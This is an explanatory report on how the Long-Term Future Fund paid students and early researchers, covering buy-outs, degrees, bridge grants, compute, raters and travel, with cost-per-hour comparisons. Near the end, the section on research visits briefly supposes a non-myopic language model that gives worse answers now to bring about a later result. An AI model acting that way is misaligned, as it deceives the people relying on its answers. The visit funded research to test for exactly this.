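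Teaching can also benefit the student. David Reber, a PhD student in AI at Columbia University, received $20,000 from the LTFF in late 2021 to free up time over nine and a half months for reading about AI safety and finding mentors. Hubinger decided not to fund a teaching buy-out as well, because he thought Reber would benefit from teaching at that stage and was too unsure about Reber's own research to pay for much more of it. DiGiovanni's supervisor, by contrast, agreed that teaching an introductory class would be much worse for DiGiovanni's career than research.

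A student who hasn't taught before, or who wants an academic job, learns a lot from a first semester of teaching and much less from a fifth. A buy-out from teaching looks better the longer a student has already taught and the clearer their research plan is. Becker's covered three years from near the start of his PhD, when a student is least likely to have much teaching experience or a clear plan. Ozzie Gooen, the guest manager who evaluated the grant for EA Funds, found Becker's research fairly standard for academic forecasting and thought the big question was what Becker would do afterwards.

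British students need teaching buy-outs less, since those with UKRI funding can turn down teaching and keep their stipend. For them, a buy-out replaces only what they would have earned by teaching. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave Gary O'Brien £8,000 for a buy-out in the last year of a PhD, to research the suffering of wild animals. At UKRI's recommended limit of six hours a week, 30 weeks of teaching would take 180 hours, so the grant would come to about £44 an hour.

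### Paying for a whole degree

Gleave was hesitant about paying for PhDs because of adverse selection. Governments, universities, private endowments and supervisors all fund doctorates, and most of the people the LTFF would want to support can get money from one of them. The LTFF's applicants will therefore include a disproportionate number of people whom other funders have turned down.

Funders can answer this objection by looking for applicants whom other funders rejected, or never considered, for reasons unrelated to ability. Amon Elders applied to the LTFF for money to do a PhD in AI at Oxford. He wasn't a British citizen, and after Brexit he was ineligible for most funding. The deadlines for the rest had passed, so he would have had to wait a year. The LTFF gave him $250,000. He eventually had offers from five universities, including Cambridge, Imperial College London and University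 College London.

Elders's grant of $250,000 is about what an overseas student's doctorate costs. It was worth roughly £179,000 at the exchange rate Gleave used that spring. The University of Warwick's higher overseas fee for 2026–27 and the UKRI minimum stipend together come to £54,915 a year, so the grant would cover a little over three years.

Funding a whole degree can cost less per hour than a top-up, because it pays for all of a student's research rather than a few additional hours a week. A student who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year over three and a half years puts in 6,720 hours, which works out to $37 an hour. This assumes the student would otherwise have done no research of this kind. If there was a 50% chance that the student would have found other money, the expected cost per additional hour doubles to $74, and at a 63% chance it reaches $100.

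The grant looks less worthwhile if it only brings the degree forward. Elders's alternative was to wait a year, and one year of work is 1,920 hours. If the grant gained only that year, the LTFF paid $130 an hour, which is somewhere between slightly for and slightly against on Gleave's scale. The uncertain part of the calculation for a top-up is the number of hours, while for a degree it is what the person would have done without the grant. The fund can learn a fair amount about that by asking which other funders the applicant was eligible for and when their deadlines were.

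Timing and eligibility explain several smaller grants. Toby Bonvoisin was offered a place at Oxford to model how viruses spread in hospitals, but the offer came too late for other funding to cover his first seven months. The LTFF paid him $18,000 so that he did not have to borrow the money or postpone. Chad DeChant, a final-year PhD student in computer science at Columbia, had changed supervisors to work on getting AI agents to report their own actions accurately, and his new supervisor had no grant to pay him from. He received $90,000 to finish. Neither student had been rejected in a funding competition. The effect of DeChant's grant is harder to assess, because a student so close to the end has a strong reason to find another way to finish.

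The LTFF could also reduce adverse selection by letting an academic choose the students. Krueger's $200,000 was partly for recruiting students, because he had been appointed at Cambridge after many funding deadlines and places for international students were limited. Gleave looked through a list of Krueger's prospective students and thought several were strong. He accepted that Krueger might pick someone the fund would have rejected, but reasoned that a new professor has a strong incentive to recruit well and could make quick offers with unrestricted money. He also guessed that students from a group focused on AI safety would save six months to a year of reading after they graduated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed that the first $120,000 of anything it gave Krueger would go back to the LTFF, so the LTFF might end up paying only $80,000.

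An anonymous student received $63,259 in April 2022 for a PhD in "Safe and Trusted AI", on ways to make neural networks easier to interpret. The public entry is a single line with no explanation. The amount is about three times the annual stipend of the Oxford student whom Gleave described, so it could have paid for three years' living costs while someone else covered the fees. It could equally have covered part of an overseas student's fees. Outsiders can't tell whether the grant replaced a studentship or topped one up, so they can't compare it with the alternatives.

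Aryeh Englander's $100,000 grant replaced part of a salary, and it paid for a qualification more than for research. An hourly rate would be a poor way to judge it, because any gain would come years later. The grant resembles one of the situations Gleave had in mind, in which an experienced person would lose a lot of income by studying. It also shows how much more this kind of support costs when the person already earns a good salary.

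Master's degrees raise less concern about adverse selection, because scholarships for them are much scarcer than for PhDs and many good students have to borrow or pay their own way. The LTFF gave Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, $27,645 to cover the fees for a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger said he generally favoured applications from people who cared about AI safety and wanted to gain skills or a credential in machine learning, so he looked mainly for reasons to say no. Alexandru had little experience, but an earlier grant from Open Philanthropy to study AI on his own showed that he was serious. Hubinger thought the field needed more researchers and saw no sign that Alexandru would do harm.

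That is a low standard of proof, and funding everyone who met it would be expensive. The Center on Long-Term Risk has paid higher amounts for several master's degrees, including £39,180 for Sylvester Kollin's fees and living costs at the London School of Economics and $144,579 in total for Treutlein, whose degree started late and ran longer than planned. Its managers usually relied on what they knew about the person. Treutlein had worked for the Center, and two of the three managers had been his colleagues. Having seen his work helped them with adverse selection, but applicants from outside such circles don't have the same advantage. The managers acknowledged the conflict of interest and made the grant anyway.

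For a student who would otherwise need a job, even a fairly small grant frees a lot of time. Rory Svarc, a second-year master's student in economics at Birkbeck in London, could not take out a student loan because it was his second graduate degree. He estimated that $28,528 would spare him about 45 hours a week of full-time work. Over a 50-week year, that is 2,250 hours at under $13 each. The time was mainly for study, and the managers suspected that he would save fewer hours than he estimated.

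The most extensive support covers a whole undergraduate degree. In late 2021 Bergal approved $250,000 for Kristaps Zilgalvis, who lived in Belgium, to study biology for four years at the University of California San Diego. He hoped to work on preventing catastrophic pandemics, and a biosecurity researcher he had worked with gave him a good reference. Without the grant he would have worked for a few years to save up or taken on a large loan. Bergal worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who pretended to care about the fund's priorities. An 18-year-old has little record to show that their interest is sincere, and $250,000 is a strong incentive to say the right things in an interview.

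### University, tax and visa rules

A student may lose some or all of a top-up at universities that cap a student's total support, or that can reduce their own award when outside money arrives, as Stanford's computer science department can. If a department cut its payments by the full $20,000 of a grant, the student would gain nothing and the grant would in effect be a donation to the university. If it cut them by half, an hour that should have cost the funder $100 would cost $200.

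A funder can avoid some of this by paying for things the university doesn't, such as summer, or by asking the department to confirm in writing that it won't reduce the stipend. It can also pay the university directly on agreed terms, as the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund did with Treutlein's grant to Toronto. Universities often add indirect costs to grants they handle. The fund will pay at most 10% on top of direct costs, so a $20,000 top-up would cost it no more than $22,000.

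A teaching buy-out needs the department's agreement from the start, because the department has to find someone else to teach. Students also lose benefits that come with the job, so a grant that only matches the stipend will be too small. At the University of Colorado Boulder, for instance, such a grant would leave a student with new bills for tuition, fees and health insurance.

The tax on a grant depends on the country and on how the student spends the money. In the United States, degree students generally pay no income tax on scholarship money spent on tuition and required fees, but they do on money for rent and food. Charities seldom deduct the tax in advance, so the student must set it aside. For someone who pays 20% in tax, a $20,000 top-up is worth $16,000. If the hours gained fall in proportion, a grant that would have cost the funder $100 per hour gained costs $125. In Britain, full-time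 students generally pay no income tax on scholarships, so the same grant is worth more to them.

Overseas students also have to consider their visa conditions. A British student visa generally limits degree students to 20 hours of work a week in term time and does not allow self-employment. In the United States, students on the usual F-1 visa need permission for most work off campus. A scholarship that requires nothing in return doesn't normally count as work, but payment for carrying out a specified project may, and many small grants to individuals are worded like such payments. The wording of the grant agreement therefore matters most for overseas students, whom other funders are most likely to exclude.

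Sometimes a university's rules prevent a group from spending money it already has. Gooen observed that the most prestigious universities seemed to have some of the most restrictive funding policies. He had paid contractors on a forecasting project through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that hires people and handles spending for university research groups, and was confident that he couldn't have done so otherwise. In 2021 the LTFF sent $60,000 through the same organisation to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, some of it for seed grants to graduate students.

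## Paid research time before a PhD and between positions

Someone between degrees has no stipend or teaching job, so a grant has to cover their rent and food while they study or do research, usually for two months to a year.

The three kinds of grant for people before a PhD or between positions differ in how certain the recipient's next step is. An upskilling grant goes to someone who hopes for a career in research but may not have applied for anything yet. A pre-PhD research grant funds work on a research project, often alongside an established researcher, for someone who is applying to doctoral programmes or soon will be. A bridge grant goes to someone who has already secured a post or another grant.

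Many grants combine training with support until a position starts. Conor McGlynn's $17,220 was for upskilling, but he already had a PhD place at Harvard. In April 2023 an anonymous applicant received $14,488 for a course and six months of study before joining the Civil Service Fast Stream, the British government's graduate scheme, that September. Both grants paid for better preparation for a position the recipient already had. A grant to someone who only hopes for a research job might pay for a year of study that doesn't lead to one.

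Grants for that kind of study varied widely in size. Bergal and colleagues list a June 2022 grant of $110,000 for an anonymous applicant's year of upskilling, and an August 2022 grant of $14,000 for Luca De Leo's year of study and related projects. Private study is also awkward for a charity to fund, because it benefits the student more obviously than the public. For that reason, in late 2021 the LTFF passed a $60,000 request from Peter Hartree to a private funder. Hartree, who had worked for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wanted to spend six months on independent study. By 2023 the fund's lawyers had asked the managers to publish a note on the subject, which explained that encouraging qualified people to learn about global catastrophic risks was one of the fund's charitable purposes.

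### Working with a researcher before a PhD

In January 2023 the LTFF gave Charlie Griffin $35,000 to spend eight months assisting academics, building skills and doing his own research. Two months later it gave Max Kaufmann $45,000 to spend nine months working with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans and others. Kaufmann had already received $7,000 in April 2022 and $20,000 that November, during a year of trying out research. The public entries don't mention a doctorate for either of them, but both arrangements resemble the research assistant jobs that people often take before applying for a PhD.

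The fund gave fuller reasons for its 2021 grant of $28,320 to James Bernardi to work for eight months with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Cohen had written a theoretical paper about an AI agent that behaves cautiously when it is unsure what might happen, and he wanted a working demonstration. The fund had earlier given David Reber $3,273 to build one, but Reber stopped working with Cohen, who chose Bernardi to replace him.

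Evan Hubinger, who managed both grants, doubted that the paper's guarantees would hold for modern machine learning systems. He funded the project anyway because Cohen had done useful work before, and he thought proven researchers should have a kind of tenure that let them follow their own ideas. According to Bergal and colleagues, he also preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. He had funded Reber partly because small requests faced a lower bar, but that argument was weaker for this grant, which was almost nine times as large.

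The fund relied on mentors in other cases too. Benedikt Hoeltgen received $19,020 for ten months of research with Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner, who worked in Yarin Gal's machine learning group at Oxford. Adam Gleave expected the experience to help Hoeltgen get into a top PhD programme. Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. According to Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka knew little about Eziz but was keen for more people to work with Wentworth.

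This is a quick way to decide, and a good researcher probably judges an assistant better than a part-time fund manager can. But the mentor gets a free assistant, so he has less reason to be choosy than an employer who pays the salary. An informal partnership can also end within months, as happened when Reber left.

Lee Sharkey's grant depended less on a mentor. He received $44,668 to spend the year before his PhD studying ways to monitor what happens inside AI agents while they run. Asya Bergal sent his proposal to several AI safety researchers, who thought it potentially promising, and she had seen some preliminary work. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), she concluded that he was likely to make progress on his own.

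Many similar grants followed MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. In 2022, when the LTFF gave it $316,000, the programme lasted eight weeks and its mentors included Hubinger and Wentworth. Some participants later applied to the LTFF to fund three months to a year of further research, often called an extension. The table compares several extensions with the other research periods.

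| Recipient | Arrangement | Grant | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | With two researchers at Oxford | $19,020 | 10 months | $1,902 |
| James Bernardi | With an Oxford doctoral student | $28,320 | 8 months | $3,540 |
| Lee Sharkey | Own project before a PhD | $44,668 | 12 months | $3,722 |
| Charlie Griffin | Assisting academics, own research | $35,000 | 8 months | $4,375 |
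| Max Kaufmann | With Owain Evans and others | $45,000 | 9 months | $5,000 |
| Jeremy Gillen | MATS extension | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 |
| Matt MacDermott | MATS extension | $24,000 | 3 months | $8,000 |
| Anonymous | MATS extension | $48,000 | 6 months | $8,000 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | MATS extension | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 |

Hoeltgen's pay was equivalent to about $22,800 a year, close to the $21,000 stipend of the Oxford student whose income Gleave had agreed to top up, so he could go on to a British PhD without a large pay cut. Someone on $8,000 a month would lose more than half their income by taking an assistantship at the University of Maryland. The cost of living probably explains part of the difference in pay, since the first MATS participants worked in Berkeley. The LTFF also started from industry pay, which would have produced high figures for people who could work as machine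 learning engineers.

Much smaller grants can also help with an application. Jeffrey Ohl received $6,557 for tuition for one economics course at Harvard in autumn 2022, to make him a more competitive applicant to economics graduate schools. An anonymous applicant received $1,100 for several machine learning projects to build skills for a PhD in AI safety.

### The case for paying

A research period is a cheap way to find out whether someone is suited to research. Griffin's eight months cost about a seventh of the $250,000 that the LTFF set aside for Amon Elders's whole doctorate. If a grantee dislikes the work or turns out to be bad at it, they and the fund find out before committing to several years.

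The time is also cheap. At 40 hours a week, the grants in the table cost between $11 an hour for Hoeltgen and $48 an hour for Pochinkov. Gleave was very keen to pay $50 for an hour of a median junior researcher's time, which is more than any of these grants cost. Most beginners are probably less productive than the median, and some would have done part of the work anyway, but the price is low enough to allow for both.

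Funders can spend less on testing an applicant by funding the work in stages. Amrita Nair received $1,000 in July 2022 for three months of study to see whether technical AI safety suited her. She received $5,000 more in February 2023 to spend another three months on an experiment Hubinger had proposed. When Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 for a year of research on productivity and personal safety, the funders offered half at the start and half after a satisfactory progress report at six months.

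The second benefit is evidence for PhD applications. After a year in a research group, a graduate may have a paper or published code, and a letter from someone who has watched them solve problems. Professors choosing PhD students care a great deal about this evidence, because an undergraduate record mainly shows how well someone does in exams.

This could make funding a research period better value than funding a doctorate. It partly avoids the adverse selection that worried Gleave, because it helps the person compete for places that universities and governments will pay for. Hoeltgen's grant cost 7.6% of what the LTFF set aside for Elders. If it raised Hoeltgen's chance of getting a funded place by more than about eight percentage points, it was a cheaper way to add a doctoral student than paying for a whole degree. The threshold is 14 points for Griffin and 18 for Kaufmann's last grant.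 The calculation assumes that Elders would not otherwise have done a PhD and leaves out the value of any research done during the grant.

Nobody knows how much a year like this improves an applicant's chances. An increase of eight percentage points seems plausible for someone who works in a well-known group and leaves with a strong reference, but less plausible for someone who spends the year studying alone.

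### The case against unsupervised time

The managers worried most about people working alone. According to EA Funds, Gleave set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent research because he thought few people could be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year in 2021. Shimi had research experience from a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, and Hubinger had agreed to mentor him informally for about an hour a week. Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic.

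An hour a week is about 50 hours a year, probably less than a doctoral student gets from meetings, seminars and conversations with other students. It is enough to stop someone spending months on a hopeless idea, but not enough to teach a beginner how to run an experiment. The arrangement therefore suited Shimi, who already had a doctorate, better than it would suit a recent graduate.

Daniel Eth, a guest manager, described the problems of independent research in detail when the LTFF gave Tegan McCaslin $80,401 in 2021. It was her third grant for such research, which included a comparison of bird and primate brains intended to inform forecasts about AI. He thought the biggest danger was that a researcher working alone would drift away from the questions that matter to the field. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and fewer people read their results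 because no organisation circulates them. Eth didn't think McCaslin had drifted, but he thought her work had received less attention than it deserved. He suggested that she publish more of it before it was finished.

He still had a reason to fund her outside a university. Her questions crossed several disciplines and required subjective judgements from very little data, and he expected many academics to dismiss such work as too speculative. That argument applies to topics that no department would accept, but not to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which plenty of academic groups now work on.

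Managers sometimes thought a job would be better than the grant they were approving. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months of interpretability research in 2023. Thomas Larsen, the manager responsible, also encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought people generally got more done in an organisation than alone. The jobs were competitive, and Larsen thought independent work was a good alternative if Bloom couldn't get one. The grant kept a promising person in the field, and Bloom received it partly because employers had too few places.

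A master's degree is another alternative. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) compares a Stanford graduate who wanted support for a master's there with people on MATS extensions. The fund's managers thought the degree carried less personal risk, because universities offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health. It would also give him a credential for a PhD or a policy job, but he might get less mentoring on alignment. Their reasoning depended on the individual, since they thought he was better at directing his own work than the median MATS graduate.

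Independent research can also be a weak signal. One of Bloom's references told the fund that he was among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course in machine learning for alignment. An employer in AI safety may know what that means, but a professor reading 300 PhD applications may not, and may not know how to judge a series of posts on a specialist forum. Even funders who know the field can find the results of a grant hard to interpret. Joe Collman received $35,000 in 2021, his third LTFF grant in two years. Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Gleave was still hesitant because Collman had produced so little writing, though he accepted that work on hard problems often produces nothing for a long time. He planned to give more weight to concrete results if Collman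 applied again.

That kind of review pressures people on short grants to choose projects that will show results quickly, because a grantee with six months of money who wants to continue has to apply again after about four. Hubinger's idea of informal tenure protects established researchers from this pressure, but beginners don't have the record to earn it.

The academic calendar makes grantees more likely to apply for a second grant. Someone who begins a six-month grant in July will finish in December, while British universities are still choosing students for the following October, and then have nine months to fill before a PhD can begin. An eight-month grant starting in February would end in September, but most of the work would come too late to help with that year's PhD application. A grant of 12 to 15 months would fit better, though it would be a more expensive test for the fund. Kaufmann's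 three grants, worth $72,000 altogether, show how a funder can end up paying for the longer period in stages.

### Bridge grants and slow decisions

A bridge grant is usually the easiest of these grants to judge, because another institution has already assessed the person. In 2021 the LTFF paid Thomas Moynihan $27,819 for six months while he waited for a grant from another funder. He was writing a book on why people have only recently begun to take the long-term future seriously. Bergal thought books were a good way to spread such ideas, and Moynihan had already written one about existential risk. Habryka looked only briefly at a larger grant of $70,000 to David Manheim for work on biosecurity policy. Manheim had planned to work with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which wanted him but could not pay him.

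In early 2023, one anonymous grantee received $12,000 for two months' living expenses while waiting to join an American think tank, and another received $11,560 for two months to finish a report on AI governance and write a related article. The second grant paid for a definite piece of work that might otherwise have gone unfinished. The first is harder to justify from its description, because someone with a job offer would probably have taken the job anyway. The one-line entry doesn't show whether the money paid for two months of useful reading or kept the person from taking a different job because they needed the income.

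In September 2022 a recent graduate with a virology PhD received $25,000 for three months to explore projects on catastrophic pandemics. At $8,333 a month, this grant cost considerably more than the other two, and the recipient had no position secured for afterwards. It was closer to an upskilling grant for a well-qualified person, and its value depended on whether three months was long enough to find the right project.

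Bridge grants become less useful with every week the fund takes to decide. Suppose someone learns in early July that a job will start in early September and applies for two months' living costs the same day. At the LTFF's median response time of 29 days, nearly half the gap has passed before they hear. They have to pay July's rent before then, so they may have found temporary work or moved back in with their parents. If the money arrives at the end of August, it replaces the savings they spent but gives them no more time for research.

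The applications that the LTFF put on hold in July 2023 had to wait for a round of fundraising, and Open Philanthropy's offer to match donations ran for six months. An independent researcher with a year-long project could start in the winter instead, but an applicant whose job began in September would have been working there for months before the matching period ended.

Accepting applications at any time made bridge grants practical, but it also contributed to the fund's delays. When the fund ran three rounds a year, urgent requests needed special treatment. In late 2020, for instance, it approved up to $150,000 outside the normal round for Richard Ngo, who had missed the standard deadlines for PhD funding at Cambridge. After the change, part-time managers had to remember a separate deadline for each applicant, as Bergal explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023).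 She thought the fund had become much less reliable after FTX collapsed, and she took a fair share of the blame. She changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadline and to encourage those with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too.

A fund could use a simpler process for bridge grants, since an applicant with a signed offer has already been selected by someone else and the gap has a known length. The fund could check the offer and pay a standard monthly amount within a week, leaving its managers more time for applicants without an offer. It would occasionally pay someone who could have managed without the money, but at about $12,000 a grant the loss would be small.

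### Paid alternatives in 2026

Mentored programmes provide the missing supervision, and they don't necessarily cost more. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $100,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into alignment research, for six additional fellows, or about $16,700 each. If the fellowship still lasted ten to twelve weeks, as it did when the fund first supported it, each fellow cost between $6,000 and $7,200 a month, a little less than most of the MATS extensions. The fellows got a mentor and a group of colleagues as well as time.

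Caleb Parikh thought MATS had substantially increased the number of people who could try alignment research under a mentor. The programme had grown from seven mentors to 15 by mid-2023, but it still received far more qualified applicants than it could take. He also pointed out that someone leaving MATS had fewer natural routes into a managed job than an intern at an organisation. While that remains true, programmes will produce more people who need a grant for the months afterwards.

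The LTFF no longer accepts applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. According to *Closing the LTFF*, few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several now run large programmes. Some offer career transition grants, which, like upskilling grants, pay people while they move into the field.

Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, makes small grants to individuals, accepts applications at any time and doesn't require an introduction. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quick decisions from a full-time team and a tolerance for failure. Full-time staff should make it easier to meet deadlines, which would help most with bridge grants. A tolerance for failure suits pre-PhD and upskilling grants because some recipients will find that research isn't for them.

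Most of the LTFF's remaining money is going to Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the non-profit that ran Lightspeed Grants. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold another round roughly every three months. That timetable can work for someone planning a year of research before a PhD, but someone with a two-month gap who just misses a round will have started their next job before the following one.

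The Transformative AI Fund also has a narrower scope than the LTFF. For now, it will support biosecurity work only where the work overlaps with AI, so the virology graduate who received $25,000 in 2022 would need a project on that overlap or a different funder.

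## Compute, equipment, travel and other research costs

A stipend covers a student's rent and food, and a teaching buy-out frees their time, but an AI safety project may also need money for computing power (compute), people to rate a model's answers, or a trip to work with someone in another country. These costs often come to a few thousand dollars or less. The LTFF made at least two dozen grants for them between 2022 and early 2024. Most of the published entries don't say whether the recipient was a student, but an experiment costs about the same for students as for other researchers.

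### Why funded students run short of compute

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Students usually share a cluster, a set of machines belonging to a department or university. Using it is typically free, but jobs wait in a queue, which gets longer before conference deadlines. Clusters also tend to limit how many GPUs one person can use and for how long.

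Some academic computing clusters have stricter access rules than others. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identifies 87 academic clusters. Twelve of them require most users to submit a proposal for peer review, which could be an obstacle for a student who needs the machines for a thesis. Nine others grant access on a simple request. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found GPUs concentrated at a few institutions. Some Australian institutions also link priority access to researchers' contributions, so a student whose supervisor has no money to contribute may wait longer.

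A supervisor can rent machines when the cluster is full, but research grants generally cover only the project described in the proposal. Students who move into AI safety on their own initiative often work on something outside their supervisor's grant. A British student may already have spent their UKRI research allowance on equipment or travel.

A cluster also doesn't cover some costs, such as human raters and the use of models that companies keep private and charge for by the word.

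### How much compute academics have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing (renting machines over the internet).

Four GPUs is also a normal number for published research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only about one paper in six reported its GPU count, and those papers may not be typical.

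Studies of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than other studies but made up only 13% of the papers. Nearly half of the papers studied models in use, and 36% studied how to adapt a model after pre-training. Much AI safety research falls into those two groups, so a student with four GPUs can do a good deal of it.

More compute seems to help a paper's reception. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more total computing power tended to produce more-cited work, although the number of GPUs alone correlated only modestly with citations. Richer institutions also have better-known researchers, which could explain part of the link. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases that conclusion on a study of papers at leading conferences on language processing.

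Older evidence suggests that compute wasn't academics' main problem. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found more concern about talent and data than about compute. Academics spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported similar use of hardware. However, academics were more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. The survey was published in 2024, so the answers come from a time when fewer researchers worked with large models. At the conferences Hao and colleagues studied, the share of papers about foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

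Universities also vary widely around this average. The US National Science Foundation pays for ACCESS, a programme that gives researchers time on shared national machines and approves small first requests quickly. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of these national resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. A newer programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the foundation gave $35 million to set up an operations centre for a permanent AI resource, but students can't yet know how easy that resource will be to use.

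The shortage is far worse in poorer countries. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) quotes a student who had learned to work out by hand how a neural network adjusts in training, but had never gained the intuition that comes from watching one learn and fail. Such a student has no experiments to put in a PhD or grant application, even if their mathematics is strong.

### What $1,500 of compute buys

Joshua Clymer received $1,500 from the LTFF in 2023–24 to rent Nvidia A100 GPUs. He had worked on communications and on bringing people into AI safety, but this was his first technical project in the field. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on harder or unfamiliar ones. This matters because people may be unable to check a model's work on the tasks where they most need its help.

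Clymer trained models on data from people who couldn't judge the harder tasks, and experts then assessed the results. The fund's managers liked the proposal because it was cheap and practical and addressed an obvious difficulty. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experiments led to a published paper and benchmark. In the paper, reward models, which score other models' answers during training, favoured answers that sounded like text from the internet instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions.

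In 2023 an A100 GPU cost roughly $1.50 to $2 an hour from smaller rental companies and nearer $4 from the largest cloud companies, so the $1,500 grant would have bought between 375 and 1,000 hours. The A100 is now an old chip, and if it rents for $1 to $3 an hour in 2026, the same money buys 500 to 1,500 hours, though prices can rise when demand is high. The table uses $2 an hour for every grant.

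| Recipient | Purpose | Compute grant | GPU-hours at $2 | Days on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer | Instruction-following benchmark | $1,500 | 750 | 8 |
| Felix Binder | Hidden messages in models' output | $2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Scott Viteri | Training models towards prosocial behaviour | $10,000 | 5,000 | 52 |
| Andrei Alexandru | Fine-tuning models for an interpretability challenge | $11,300 | 5,650 | 59 |
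| Akbir Khan | Debate between AI systems | $55,000 | 27,500 | 286 |

With 750 hours, a student today could run a respectable experiment on a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download. A model with eight billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits easily on one A100. The student could fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If each run took four hours, plus an hour of testing, the grant would pay for 150 runs, enough to compare five training methods on ten kinds of task, running each combination three times.

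In practice the student would get fewer usable runs, because some fail and others test ideas that don't work. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 published papers with the number each first author reported using. In 46% of cases the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final version. If half the runs in the example failed or tested ideas that didn't work, 75 would remain, and the student would have to drop some tasks or methods.

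This budget is too small for most work on the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 1,000 gigabytes of memory, even at one byte per parameter, so running it comfortably would take 16 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s. At $32 an hour for all 16, $1,500 would last 47 hours. A student could collect many answers from the model in that time, but a series of training runs would cost far more. For $1,500, a student can show an effect in a small model, but then has to argue that it would also appear in a large one.

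Clymer's grant was small by the standards of published work. The survey respondents' projects lasted a median of 123 days. Running four GPUs for a quarter of that time would take 2,952 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,900 at $2 an hour. Viteri's and Alexandru's grants would cover that cost, while Clymer's would cover a quarter of it.

Compute grants appeal to funders because someone else already pays for the researcher's time. A doctoral assistant at the University of Maryland earns about $1,500 to $1,600 in two weeks, so if a student loses two weeks of useful work waiting for a cluster, the delay costs as much as Clymer's whole grant. The real loss is usually smaller, because students read, write or work on something else while they wait. A compute grant is worth most when the student can't run the experiment at all without it.

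### Raters, assistants and computers

In January 2023 Robert Kirk received $10,000 to pay people to evaluate different methods of aligning language models (making them behave as their developers intend). In such evaluations, a rater usually sees two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one.

Paying raters to compare methods costs more than it might appear. Leah Pierson received $4,500 from the LTFF for 300 hours of a research assistant's time on a survey of bioethicists, which is $15 an hour. If raters earn the same, the company that recruits them adds $5 an hour, and each rater makes 20 comparisons an hour, then each comparison costs $1. A study of five methods has ten possible pairs, so with three raters for each pair it needs 30 comparisons per question. A $10,000 grant spent entirely on comparisons would cover 333 questions.

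Researchers can save money by asking another language model to choose the better answer. But a study of whether people prefer one method's results still needs some people to check that the model's choices match theirs.

Grants for equipment were smaller. Josiah Lopez-Wild received $2,500 for a computer to use for machine learning code and during a summer at the PIBBSS fellowship. Bergal and colleagues also list grants of $2,000 to Antonio Franca, $3,900 to Tim Farrelly and $4,099 to Peter Barnett, all for equipment for AI safety research. Patricio Vercesi later received $500 for a laptop to study machine learning at university.

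A student can use a laptop to write code and control rented machines, but not to train a large model. The larger grants could have bought a desktop computer with a graphics card good enough for small models. At $2 an hour, Barnett's $4,099 would instead have rented an A100 for about 2,050 hours, or 85 days of continuous use. A student who runs short tests every day may prefer their own machine, to avoid thinking about the bill each time. Renting suits someone who needs a lot of compute for one month.

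### Visits and travel

Alan Chan of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, received $12,321 for a four-month research visit to David Krueger in Cambridge, or about $3,080 a month. They planned to test whether language models are non-myopic, meaning that they take the later effects of their outputs into account. Such a model might give a worse answer now to bring about a particular result later, which would make it harder to trust. The money helped Chan work with a professor in the field without changing universities or supervisors.

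Other visits cost less. One anonymous grantee received $4,309 for a four-month placement at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and another received $2,200 to visit a different MIT group. Sienka Dounia received $8,500 in April 2024 to move from Chad to London for three months and work with a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Dounia would have had little chance of meeting this mentor otherwise.

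Conference grants were smaller still. Smitha Milli received $1,500 to take part in the Symposium on AGI Safety at Oxford. In March 2024 the LTFF gave two anonymous grantees $3,008 and $3,821 to present at a global health security conference in Sydney. These sums are well above the $300 to $1,000 that Boulder's computer science department usually gives a student for a conference. An intercontinental trip can easily cost more than the department's usual amount.

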